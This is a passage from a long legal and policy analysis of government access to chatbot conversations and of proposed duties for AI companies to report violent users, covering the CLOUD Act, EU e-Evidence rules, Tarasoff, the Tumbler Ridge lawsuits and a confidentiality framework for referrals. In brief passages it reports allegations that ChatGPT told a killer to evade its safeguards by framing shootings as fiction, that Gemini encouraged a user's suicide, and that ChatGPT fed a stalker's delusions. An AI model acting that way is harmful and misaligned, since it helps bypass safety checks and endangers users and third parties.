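The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant could not reach them, and an appeals court agreed. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States. According to a report in Lawfare, the act did not lower the standard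 for getting a warrant.

Storing a chatbot conversation in Europe does not by itself keep it from an American court. The court's access depends on whether a company that must obey it can get the data.

The act also created a procedure for challenging an order that would break foreign law. The provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow it. The user must be neither an American citizen or permanent resident nor someone living in the United States, and the disclosure must create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The court then weighs, among other things:

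- the American interest in the investigation and the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure;
- the penalties that the provider or its staff would face abroad;
- the ties that the user and the provider have to the United States;
- the importance of the data, and whether the police could get them in time by a less damaging route.

While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but does not have to produce it unless the court finds that waiting would be dangerous.

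This would be a sensible way to resolve conflicts if it were open to more countries. A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force with the United States and gives providers a similar right to object. According to Lawfare, only the United Kingdom and Australia have agreements, and talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. A provider facing a conflict with French or Irish law can still ask an American judge for restraint under older case law, but the Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts can order disclosure despite a foreign blocking law.

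Executive agreements also lift the American ban on disclosure for the other country's orders, so its government can send them straight to an American company with no American judge involved. Under the U.S. Code, an order must concern serious crime, including its prevention. It must name a specific person, account, device or other identifier, rest on credible facts and be open to independent review. It may not target Americans or infringe freedom of speech. The Attorney General certifies that the other country's laws protect privacy well enough, and no court can review that certification.

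The British agreement took effect in October 2022. OpenAI serves British users through its American company, so a British authority can use the agreement to demand a Manchester user's conversations directly from the company in San Francisco. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, which argues against a Canadian agreement, reports that Britain sent more than 20,000 orders to American providers in two years, overwhelmingly to intercept live communications rather than collect stored ones. Its objection that no judge authorises each order is too strong, since British law requires a judicial commissioner to approve an interception warrant. However, a review that happens only when someone contests enforcement would satisfy the American conditions.

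### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It removes the government of the provider's country from most of the process. A court in Lyon, for example, can send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in Dublin, and the provider has ten days to answer, according to *E-evidence Regulation* by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody. The limit is eight hours in an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to a person's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

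A prosecutor can sign an order for account details or for data that merely identify a user. An order for content needs a judge's approval, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though some crimes such as terrorism qualify regardless. If the police want content and the suspect or the crime has links outside France, the French authority must notify the Irish one, which can refuse on grounds such as press freedom or a manifest breach of fundamental rights. In an emergency, the provider sends the data first and the Irish authority has 96 hours to object.

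This is close to what police had asked for, and a judge still decides on access to content. It has two gaps when applied to chatbots.

The regulation may not cover all of them. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users where storage is "a defining component" of the service. A chatbot with group chats fits the first description. The argument for covering an ordinary one-to-one chatbot depends on its saved history. That argument is harder to make than under the Digital Services Act, where storing information at the user's request is enough, because many people would use a chatbot just as happily if it saved nothing.

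The other gap is that an order must serve criminal proceedings or the search for a convicted fugitive. Officers who are only worried about someone cannot use one, however short its deadline, until there is at least an attempted or prepared crime to investigate.

The regulation is more generous than the CLOUD Act to providers facing conflicting foreign laws. Under Article 17, a provider can object within ten days if complying would break the law of any non-EU country. If the issuing authority insists, a court in that authority's country weighs the competing interests, and the provider need not comply in the meantime. The provider cannot object merely because the data are on a server abroad.

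An American company will need that procedure. If its US parent holds the conversation, the Stored Communications Act forbids sending the contents to a French court, because France has no executive agreement with the United States. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) concludes that only an agreement between the EU and the United States can solve this problem, and that the two sides are unlikely to reach one while their political relations are frozen.

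### Blocking rules in Europe and China

Article 48 of the GDPR is the EU's main blocking rule for personal data. A foreign court judgment or administrative decision that demands personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not rule out other grounds for transferring data abroad. In June 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published its final guidelines on the article. The law firm Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* explains that, under the guidelines, a foreign demand does not by itself give the company a legal basis to use the data or a ground to transfer them. The company needs both, and an agreement between the countries may supply them.

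Without an agreement, the company must rely on one of the exceptions in Article 49. The exception for protecting life, like the one in Article 9, does not cover a suspect who is able to consent. Another covers "important reasons of public interest", but only if EU or national law recognises the interest.

The scope of this exception is disputed. In the Microsoft case, the European Commission told the US Supreme Court in 2017 that EU law recognises the fight against serious crime as such an interest, so some transfers under an American warrant could be lawful. Regulators, who impose the fines, have read the exception more narrowly. If the Commission is right, the conflict between American warrants and the GDPR is much smaller than it looks, at least for serious crime.

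China's rules have no comparable list of exceptions. Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, forbid organisations and individuals in China to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies data stored there unless the Chinese authorities approve. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider whose privacy policy says it stores users' data in China, would need that approval before it could give German police a Berlin user's conversations, even under a German court order. For serious breaches of the personal information law, companies can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of their turnover in the previous year.

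### An example: a California warrant for a user in Lyon

Suppose a federal prosecutor in San Francisco suspects a man in Lyon of extorting money from a California hospital. A judge issues a warrant requiring OpenAI's American company to hand over six months of the man's ChatGPT conversations and forbids the company to tell him.

OpenAI would probably first reply that it is the wrong company. The man's contract is with OpenAI Ireland, and under its policy foreign police should normally go through Irish legal process. The prosecutor can answer that the American company runs the systems and can retrieve the conversations, so they are within its control. If the judge agrees, the company must hand them over. It cannot use the CLOUD Act's special motion, because neither France nor Ireland has an executive agreement. It can argue from the older case law that the judge should not order disclosure,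 but the judge may well do so anyway. A company that still refuses can be held in contempt.

The same handover may breach the GDPR. The United States could have asked Ireland for the conversations under a treaty, but the prosecutor did not use it, so Article 48 gives the warrant no effect in Ireland. OpenAI would have to persuade the Irish regulator that the public-interest exception covers a handover in a case of hospital extortion, or face a fine.

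The American company risks contempt and the Irish one a fine, while the prosecutor faces almost no legal risk. American law protects a provider from lawsuits in American courts over data it disclosed under a warrant, but that protection has no force in Lyon or Dublin. European regulators are not publicly known to have fined anyone simply for obeying an American criminal warrant, so a company has an obvious reason to comply with the American court, which will punish it for refusing.

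The user bears the practical risk. He may not learn of the search until his arrest, and an American court is unlikely to exclude the evidence just because the handover broke European law. A German case suggests that asking the provider might not help either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) reports that a person asked a service provider whether American agencies had accessed their data. The provider refused to answer because American surveillance law bound it to secrecy. On 3 June 2025, the Regional Court of Bonn accepted that the provider could not obey both laws and excused it from the duty to answer.

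### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for chatbot users' data. OpenAI's latest figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page, and the earlier ones from its half-yearly reports. In the table, the number in brackets is how many requests led the company to provide data.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
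|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

For the first half of 2026, OpenAI gives only the number of requests it received. These counts leave out conversations that the company reported on its own initiative. They also leave out American national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 249 for OpenAI in the second half of 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft report government requests for all their services combined, so their totals do not show how many concerned a chatbot.

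The number of government requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months, still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. The company's own reports already outnumber government requests by about 160 to one, although each report takes far less effort than a warrant and many concern a single image.

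In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Its report does not explain why the other nine produced no data. They may have come from impostors or from officers who had no real emergency, or they may have concerned accounts that did not exist. Still, such a low rate gives an officer with a real emergency good reason to prefer a binding order with an eight-hour deadline.

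Future orders will probably yield more data. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and rights organisations, Abdalla (2026) notes that AI agents with access to a user's email or browser may collect private messages, screenshots and login details. Whether the police can get this data depends on whether the company keeps it and can link it to a person.

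### The suspect nobody has noticed

The main objection to waiting for an order is that somebody has to suspect the user first. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, which is roughly what supporters of waiting for an order recommend. Unless the police already suspected the owner of the account, they had no reason to ask for the conversations, and a faster procedure would have made no difference.

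Defenders can reply that we accept this limit elsewhere. Nobody expects a telephone company to listen to calls in case a customer is planning a murder, and requiring it to do so would open everyone's calls to inspection. Police also hear about dangerous people from relatives, teachers and neighbours, and can then use a quick order to see what the person has been telling a chatbot. In the meantime, the provider can direct the user to a crisis line.

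The comparison with telephone companies is weaker than it seems, because a chatbot provider's reviewers sometimes know what users say and a telephone company does not. Once an employee has read a credible plan to kill a named person, refusing to tell the police protects very little of the user's privacy and may lead to that person's death. The argument for waiting for an order is much stronger for fraud, drug dealing or theft, where the police can usually wait for a complaint and then get a warrant, and where a company that reported every suspicion would report a great many innocent people.

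That is why few people hold the strict version of this view. The Stored Communications Act and OpenAI's policy both have emergency exceptions. The more common position is that a company should wait for an order unless there is a threat to life, which leaves the hard question of how certain the company must be of that threat.

### Reverse-prompt warrants after Chatrie

Police can also use an order to find a suspect they have not identified. In a reverse search, they ask a company to identify everyone who was in a certain place or typed certain words. The chatbot version is a reverse-prompt warrant, which demands the identity of anyone who entered a given prompt. The Homeland Security warrant for the darknet suspect worked this way, but it sought only one account. Best Lawyers therefore classes it with ordinary demands about a single suspect, and treats a request for every user who asked about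 some topic as a different kind of legal dispute.

Google's experience suggests that such searches can spread quickly. It received its first geofence warrant, a warrant for data on all phones near a crime scene, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant for the location records of phones within 150 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data, then more detail on a shorter list, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained his location records, even though the records covered only two hours and were held by a private company. It rejected the government's argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google.

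The reasoning seems to extend easily to chatbot conversations. The Court compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even though a company stores them. Chatbot conversations resemble emails more closely than location history does. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would have treated the records as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called them his and let him edit and delete them. Chatbot users can usually delete their conversations too. In dissent, Justice Alito warned that the ruling would send "seismic waves" through the law on searches.

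But the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, a question that reverse-prompt warrants also raise. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the appeal court for Virginia and neighbouring states, to decide whether each stage had probable cause and was specific enough. Another appeal court, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. The Supreme Court also noted that its ruling does not cast doubt on geofence searches without a warrant in a genuine emergency. Police who learned of an imminent bombing might argue that they could likewise search everyone's prompts without a warrant.

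Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn doubted that Chatrie would settle the matter for AI companies, and it has not. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, also written before the ruling, she asked whether prosecutors would seek out sympathetic judges and whether OpenAI would fight a warrant for prompts about protests or abortion. A demand for everyone who typed a certain phrase does not meet OpenAI's policy, which requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but a court could still order the company to comply.

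Justice Jackson's separate opinion in Chatrie weakens the idea that a company can leave everything to the judge. At the second stage, the police asked for further data on all 19 phones on the first list, and nothing in the warrant prevented them from getting it. They cut the request to nine phones because Google insisted. In July 2025 Google moved location histories onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

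## The case for a legal duty to report dangerous users

A court order helps the police only if they already have a suspect or know which words to search for. Sometimes a provider's reviewers are the only people who know that a user may be planning to kill someone, and American law lets them choose not to report it. Supporters of a reporting duty want the law to require a report.

The best argument for a duty to report is that providers have reasons to stay silent. A provider that reports a user risks bad publicity and the loss of customers who came for privacy. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks companies are also reluctant to show the police how their own product answered a violent user, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. A company that stays silent faces few consequences unless someone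 dies and the family sues. A legal duty would make those consequences more serious, and it would give a court or regulator a say in how serious a threat must be before the company has to act.

Supporters also point out that the law already demands this of therapists, who have much stronger reasons to keep secrets.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to hold him. They picked him up, decided he was rational and let him go. The director of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further steps and to destroy the psychologist's notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in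 October Poddar killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that her parents could sue on these allegations. Normally nobody has a legal duty to control another person or to warn those whom that person endangers. The court relied on an exception for people with a "special relationship" to the dangerous person or the victim. Earlier cases had held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease, so the court reasoned that a therapist's relationship with the patient was enough. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must therefore take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim.

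The claim against the therapists went ahead even though they had told the police, because nobody had warned Tarasoff. The campus police had questioned Poddar and freed him, but knowing about the danger did not give them a duty to her because they had no special relationship with him.

Psychiatrists' organisations objected that therapists cannot predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The court answered that the law requires only reasonable skill, and that a bad outcome does not prove negligence. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. The therapists in this case had predicted correctly.

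California later narrowed the rule. In 1980 its Supreme Court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that recognise neither.

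### A narrow duty for AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts could recognise a similar duty for AI companies. A therapist who warns someone breaks a professional duty of confidentiality that AI companies in the United States usually don't have, so a legal obligation to warn would create less conflict for them. This argument would be somewhat weaker if legislators gave chatbot conversations the same protection as medical consultations, but therapists must warn despite that protection.

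Lior would begin with the conversations that a company's software already flags as dangerous, and expects companies to keep staff out of the rest. Tumbler Ridge is a relatively easy case under this approach because a system flagged the account and people reviewed it. Courts would settle the remaining questions case by case, including whether a company must restrict an account, call the police or alert an emergency contact. A jury would consider what the staff did with what they knew, and would not have to find a defect in the model.

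Lior would also consider a duty to protect users from themselves. In Gavalas v. Google, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself, and that Google had flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. In such a case, it may be better to tell a relative than the police.

A company that must act on what it knows may try to avoid learning about dangerous users. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, given the evidence that serious harm is already occurring. That seems right for a company that switches off its scanning to avoid liability, but less certain for one that never had access to the conversations.

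### The banking model

Marple proposes that chatbot companies file reports like those American banks file, because he thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. A bank that suspects a transaction is linked to crime must send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, usually within 30 days. The bank may not tell the customer, and federal law protects it from being sued over the report.

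This would spare reviewers from making the kind of prediction that troubled the psychiatrists. It would also produce far more reports, because banks can face large fines for reporting too little but rarely suffer for reporting too much. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns in The Star's article that police can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable. The clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material already has this problem, according to 2024 research by Grossman and colleagues, cited by Cheon and colleagues, which found weak reports and overloaded police. Those reports concern images that are illegal in themselves, whereas most violent sentences typed into a chatbot are legal.

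Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, objects that if the law made companies do police work, they might become agents of the government, and their searches of users' messages would then need to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Courts have mostly rejected this argument against the existing duty to report child abuse material, partly because that law does not require anyone to search for it. A duty to report only what companies find in searches they choose to run could probably survive too, but it would give them a reason to stop searching.

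### The lawsuits

In November 2026 OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits brought over the Tumbler Ridge shooting by victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the killer's account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold.

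Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on Tarasoff and argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for the killer. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the 1976 Tarasoff ruling grew out of a wider rule about special relationships, and the 1985 statute only limits therapists' liability. Stacey will find it harder to show that a company has a special relationship with a user of its chatbot. The 1976 court left open whether foreseeable harm could create a duty without such a relationship. In 2021 the same court held that it could not, unless some other circumstance created one, such as the defendant's part in causing the danger.

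The plaintiffs may have a better argument under ordinary negligence law, which already requires care from those who help someone do something dangerous. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, observes that Tarasoff is unusual because it applies to people who did nothing to cause the harm. If ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, the families may not need the comparison with therapists. The post warns that the same reasoning could require a car to report a driver who seems drunk.

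OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This defence applies more readily to claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that employees should have called the police.

The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on 3 December that the killer's conversations should become public on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act but failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. The ruling does not settle whether the act covers chatbots, because it was about sealing documents and OpenAI had the burden of proof. It does suggest that providers may not be able to rely on the act as a reason for not disclosing conversations.

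British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation "inexcusable and disgraceful", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). When the province sued in September, Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give it the killer's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that besides damages the province seeks an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the court granted that order, a judge would in effect create a referral rule before any legislature had.

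A survivor of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another filing, the widow of a man killed in the shooting argued that free speech does not protect the company.

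A woman suing as Jane Doe has brought the case with facts closest to Tarasoff. She alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She had reported him to OpenAI, which called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies.

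| Case | What the company knew beforehand | Who was in danger | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Reviewers had read messages about gun violence | No named target has become public | OpenAI's November motion to dismiss awaits a ruling |
| Florida State University | OpenAI says it could not have known of the plan | People on a campus | OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026; a widow answered its free-speech defence in October |
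| Doe v. OpenAI | The victim had complained, by her account | Doe herself | Complaint, spring 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google | 38 flags on the account, by the father's account | The user | Complaint, March 2026 |

A court that required an identifiable victim could accept Doe's claim and reject the claims from Tumbler Ridge. That would be strange, because a threat to a whole school is worse than a threat to one person. Some American courts ask only whether the harm was foreseeable. If a company could meet its duty by calling the police, the duty would not need to depend on an identifiable victim.

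### Bills in 2026

Legislators have mostly preferred crisis messages to police reports. California's proposed PAUSE Act (Assembly Bill 1988) covers "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intention to harm oneself or others. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a companion chatbot would have to respond to them with a warning. The summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, also lists a pause in the conversation and contact details for the 988 crisis line. Operators would keep a record of such statements and, from 2028, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, a health body. Neither the analysis nor the BillTrack50 summary mentions the police.

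*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) groups American state and federal bills under headings such as age verification, content safety and harm prevention, but has no main heading for police referral. No bill in Congress or a state legislature is widely known to impose a general duty to report violent users, though one could be in committee. Canada's Bill C-34 would require crisis intervention and a published policy, but its guidelines on calling the police would not be binding.

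Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes something close to a general duty to report, if chatbots count as hosting services. Britain requires reports only about terrorism. Neither duty gives victims' families the clear right to damages that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want.

### How far a provider resembles a therapist

A therapist has met the patient, perhaps many times, and has a professional standard to follow, whereas a provider's software processes fragments of conversation from hundreds of millions of strangers. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is planning a killing, and that the software flags 99 per cent of them and one in ten thousand of everyone else. These rates are invented and generous to the software. It would flag 792 people who were planning a killing and about 80,000 who were not.

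Some of those others would be novelists, or researchers testing how the chatbot handles threats. Marple acknowledges this but finds a conversation easier to judge than a search query, because it contains much more. However, reviewers cannot ignore everything labelled a story, because the label can be a disguise. CP24 relays a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge killer to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

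The Tarasoff court could treat a mistaken warning as a minor harm partly because it was thinking of a phone call to the victim, which would not take away the patient's liberty. A provider's report is more likely to bring armed officers to the user's door, as happened in Florida. That is sometimes justified, but a mistaken report does more harm than the mistaken warning the court had in mind.

The best reply is to impose the duty only after a person has reviewed the conversation. Software flags would then create no liability by themselves, and reviewers could check, as Zadig's team at Yahoo does, where the user lives, what else they have posted and whether they have the means to carry out the threat. This duty would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, but not the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days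 earlier, and OpenAI's investigator looked for his account only after the police had identified him.

Supporters can also propose limiting liability to what reviewers actually knew, which would protect a company from a jury's hindsight. California's statute for therapists similarly requires that the patient communicated a threat. But a company could then tell reviewers not to write down their conclusions, much as the director of psychiatry in Berkeley ordered the psychologist's notes destroyed. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that reviewers saw a credible threat and their superiors did not, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts. A workable law would have to require a written decision with reasons and treat the reviewers' view as the company's knowledge.

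The third safeguard is to bar users from suing companies over mistaken reports made in good faith. Banks have this protection. But a company that faces damages for staying silent and no penalty for a bad report will report almost everything. Limiting both the duty and the protection to credible threats to life would reduce that incentive, and police would still need warrants for data about fraud and drug offences.

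### When the user lives under another country's law

OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear the Tumbler Ridge cases, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation. If California law applies because the reviewers work there, an American duty would cover users everywhere, but if the law of the place of the killing applies, the same reviewers would owe different duties depending on where a user lives. Canadian law may also be less helpful to the families on warnings. In 1999 Canada's Supreme Court allowed professionals to break confidentiality when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, but did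 not create a general duty to warn.

A therapist in California meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. For a chatbot provider, warning the victim could be illegal. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it allows emergency disclosure of a message's contents only to American authorities. Contents include a message's meaning, so the provider could not paraphrase the message either. A company with a Canadian user would have to rely on the FBI to alert the RCMP and the intended victim. A state court could hardly punish a provider for failing to do what federal law forbids, so Congress would have to amend the act before providers could be held to the therapist's full duty.

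The GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or national law, so a California court's ruling cannot provide a legal basis for reporting European users, however heavy the penalty for ignoring it. The UK GDPR likewise recognises only obligations under domestic law. A foreign duty could count only if an international agreement had made it part of EU or national law.

A narrow duty to report would conflict less with European law than a broad one. If a man in Lyon describes a credible plan to kill his wife, the GDPR's vital-interests basis allows a report whether or not American law requires one, although sending the data to the FBI still needs a legal ground for the transfer. A broad duty, modelled on banks' reports to FinCEN, would also cover vague suspicions that do not meet the vital-interests test, so American law could require a company to send a report on a user in Lyon that European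 law forbids.

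## The case for keeping conversations confidential, with narrow exceptions

Supporters of confidentiality treat conversations with a chatbot as private by default, so a company has to justify reporting one, whereas under a reporting duty it has to justify staying silent about a dangerous user. Unlike people who want companies to wait for a court order, they accept that a company may go to the police without one when a life is at stake, and they try to define those cases in advance.

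Cheon and colleagues have developed this view in the most detail. Their argument builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. They set conditions that would justify a referral and check whether companies' published policies include them.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in 2004 and developed it in a 2010 book. A patient who tells a doctor about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a nurse but not her employer. On Nissenbaum's account, telling the employer violates her privacy because it breaks the norms of the setting where she spoke, whether or not the drinking was a secret.

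Any flow of information has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal requirement. Changing any one of them creates a different flow, which needs its own justification.

In a police referral, the recipient of a user's message and the condition for sharing it change repeatedly over the five stages from the message to the courtroom, and account details may be added to the text. Cheon and colleagues compare each stage with the original conversation because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

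The theory starts from a norm, but chatbots are too new to have settled ones. Cheon and colleagues therefore assume that, by default, a company may use conversations only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They accept scanning and staff review to prevent abuse if the company discloses how these work, but set stricter conditions for sending anything to the state.

Some evidence suggests that users would agree with this starting point. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each person judged 30 scenarios in which their conversations went to someone else, such as a hospital, an insurer or a government agency, for purposes ranging from advertising to fighting terrorism. People were more comfortable when they were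 asked for consent, when the conversations were anonymised and when personal details were removed, but the recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect.

A police referral usually fails all three of those tests, since it identifies the user and nobody asks them first. But the survey result fits poorly with contextual integrity, which predicts that people would distinguish a hospital from a government agency. None of the scenarios involved a user threatening to kill someone, so the survey does not show that people would reject an emergency exception.

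Interviews suggest that many users have not thought much about the company behind the assistant. Disabled people interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) had detailed expectations about how the assistant should treat what they told it, but only general ones about the company. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) valued "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse".

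### Eight conditions for a referral

Cheon and colleagues look for rules in three settings that resemble a chatbot conversation: counselling, private messages and online posts. Companies store and monitor online posts, but people write them for others to read. A chatbot user is closer to someone confiding in a therapist or sending an email, so the study draws mainly on the law on counselling and private messages.

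It uses three American models: HIPAA (the federal health privacy law), the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. It then classes each condition for a referral as required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required condition cannot be justified. A referral that fails a presumptive condition can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published beforehand. Recommended conditions give the user more protection, but a referral can be justified without them.

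| Condition | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three models |
| 2. The harm is about to happen | Presumptive | All three models, in some form |
| 3. An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | California's rules only |
| 4. A person decides, from facts in the conversation, using factors the company has published | Required | All three models for the factual or good-faith basis; human review and publication are the study's additions |
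| 5. Police hear only about risks to others, and crisis services handle self-harm | Recommended | The study's addition; HIPAA would allow a report to police |
| 6. The company discloses what types of data it sends and sends only what is necessary | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| 7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user for it | Recommended, to the state | Federal law on records of addiction treatment |
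| 8. The company publishes its criteria and procedures, and tells the user about a referral once the danger has passed | Publishing required, telling the user recommended | HIPAA for publishing; telling the user unprompted is the study's addition |

The strength given to each condition does not follow mechanically from the laws. All three models require some urgency, but imminence is only presumptive here, and human review is required even though none of the models requires it. There are sensible reasons for both choices. Human review is needed because software makes mistakes and an arrest is hard to undo, while a strict rule on imminence would miss someone who has bought a gun but not chosen a date. Still, a critic who wanted more reports could adjust the strengths just as freely, for example by making an identifiable target only a recommendation.

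Cheon and colleagues apply the conditions to some invented cases:

- A user pours out anger and writes "I want to kill them", with no plan or weapon. The company does not report it.
- A user writes that he will attack a particular person tonight with a knife he has. The company reports the threat and the details needed to find him, and nothing else.
- A user plans to harm her family and then herself. The police hear about the danger to the family, and a crisis service deals with the rest.

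The Florida woman who named a sheriff's office and then wrote that she had a new gun would probably meet the conditions, if a reviewer believed her. The Strasbourg man probably would not, because he named three intelligence agencies but no date, and he was still asking how to get a firearm. Under these rules the police would not have come to his door, and he might not have received the compulsory treatment that followed.

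The seventh condition would matter most in Florida, where the messages themselves are the alleged crime. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a judge review the case before prosecutors use a referred conversation to punish someone for writing it. The judge could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user did anything beyond writing the messages. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of a different crime under the usual rules.

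### What six companies disclose

Three of the study's authors assessed the six companies' 27 public documents, which they had collected in October 2026. They answered eight questions about each company, covering the first six conditions and the two kinds of notice, for a total of 48 answers. In the first round, all three agreed on 40 answers (83 per cent). They then settled how to treat documents that conflict and judged seven answers again, after which they agreed on 41 of the 48. The majority decided the other seven.

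| Company | Grounds for passing on a conversation | Who decides | What it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others; its general privacy policy adds rights and property | Trained staff | Personal data, including use of its services |
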